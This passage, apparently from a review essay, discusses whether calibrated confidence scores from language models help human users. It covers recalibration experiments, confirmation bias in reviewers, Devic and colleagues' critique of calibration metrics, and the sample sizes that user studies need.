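People who saw inflated scores ended up as accurate as those who saw standard ones. Li and Steyvers model this learning as rescaling and shifting the log-odds of the confidence, as Platt scaling does. By this account, people can recalibrate a score like method A's in their heads. Of the people who saw reversed scores, 44% never learned to use them, compared with under 15% in the other groups.

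People in the study had much better conditions than a chatbot user does. The simulated confidences separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly (an AUROC of about 0.998 before rounding), and they got feedback every time. Someone who asks a language model about a drug interaction rarely finds out whether the answer was right.

Letting the person decide can also do worse than using the model alone. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered 55% of questions correctly on their own and 71% after interacting with a language model that scored 75% by itself. On average, the probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. A reviewer who sees the model's answer first is therefore unlikely to give an independent opinion. This also matters for the first design, where the value of a review depends on how often the reviewer corrects the model.

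### Are calibrated scores enough?

In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers judge uncertainty scores by measures such as ECE and the Brier score without checking whether better values help anyone. They examined 40 methods whose stated purpose was to help users, and the 22 benchmarks that at least two of these methods used. Only two benchmarks had realistic questions from a real task that people find hard, and none involved serious consequences.

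Devic and colleagues take their main evidence from work on older kinds of prediction model. In an experiment by Vodrahalli and co-authors, people did better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that calibrated models are suboptimal when a person combines the model's prediction with their own, and found in a later experiment that people did better when the model's confidence was aligned with theirs. Devic and colleagues want experiments that compare people who get advice with scores, advice without scores, and no advice.

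The first of these results is a weaker argument against calibrated probabilities than it seems. Suppose readers halve the log-odds of every confidence they see. A reader who sees 0.75 acts as if the chance were 0.63, and one who sees 0.90 acts as if it were 0.75. A designer who knows this should display 0.90 whenever the true chance is 0.75. The displayed number is then miscalibrated, but the designer needs an accurate probability to choose it. Exaggeration may also stop working, since the people in Li and Steyvers's experiment learned to discount inflated scores within 50 rounds.

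Hullman and colleagues' analysis predates Devic and colleagues' by three months, so it is not a reply, but it supports the same point. A designer can turn accurate probabilities into a prediction set, a warning or a coloured bar, but cannot recover the probabilities from the set. *Position* (2025) suggests that systems should express uncertainty in more than numbers and should ask the user a question when a request is incomplete. Such a system still has to decide when asking is worth the user's time, and an accurate probability helps with that too.

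The reply does not address the proof about combined judgments. When the reader has their own information, as the pharmacist did, a probability that is accurate on average can mislead them about the particular answer, however it is displayed. The designer needs data on what readers think as well as on what the model gets right.

Devic and colleagues anticipate the objection that experiments with people are too slow and expensive, and reply that deploying tools that lose users' trust costs more. Their example is a sepsis warning system from the software company Epic. It performed poorly in use, and the way it was implemented made clinicians and nurses distrust it so much that they tried to keep it out of their decisions. Experiments with people are still expensive, however. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point rise in accuracy from the level in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment,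 a researcher would need about 2,100 answers per display. At eight questions each, that is about 270 people per display instead of 48, and more if some people are consistently better than others.
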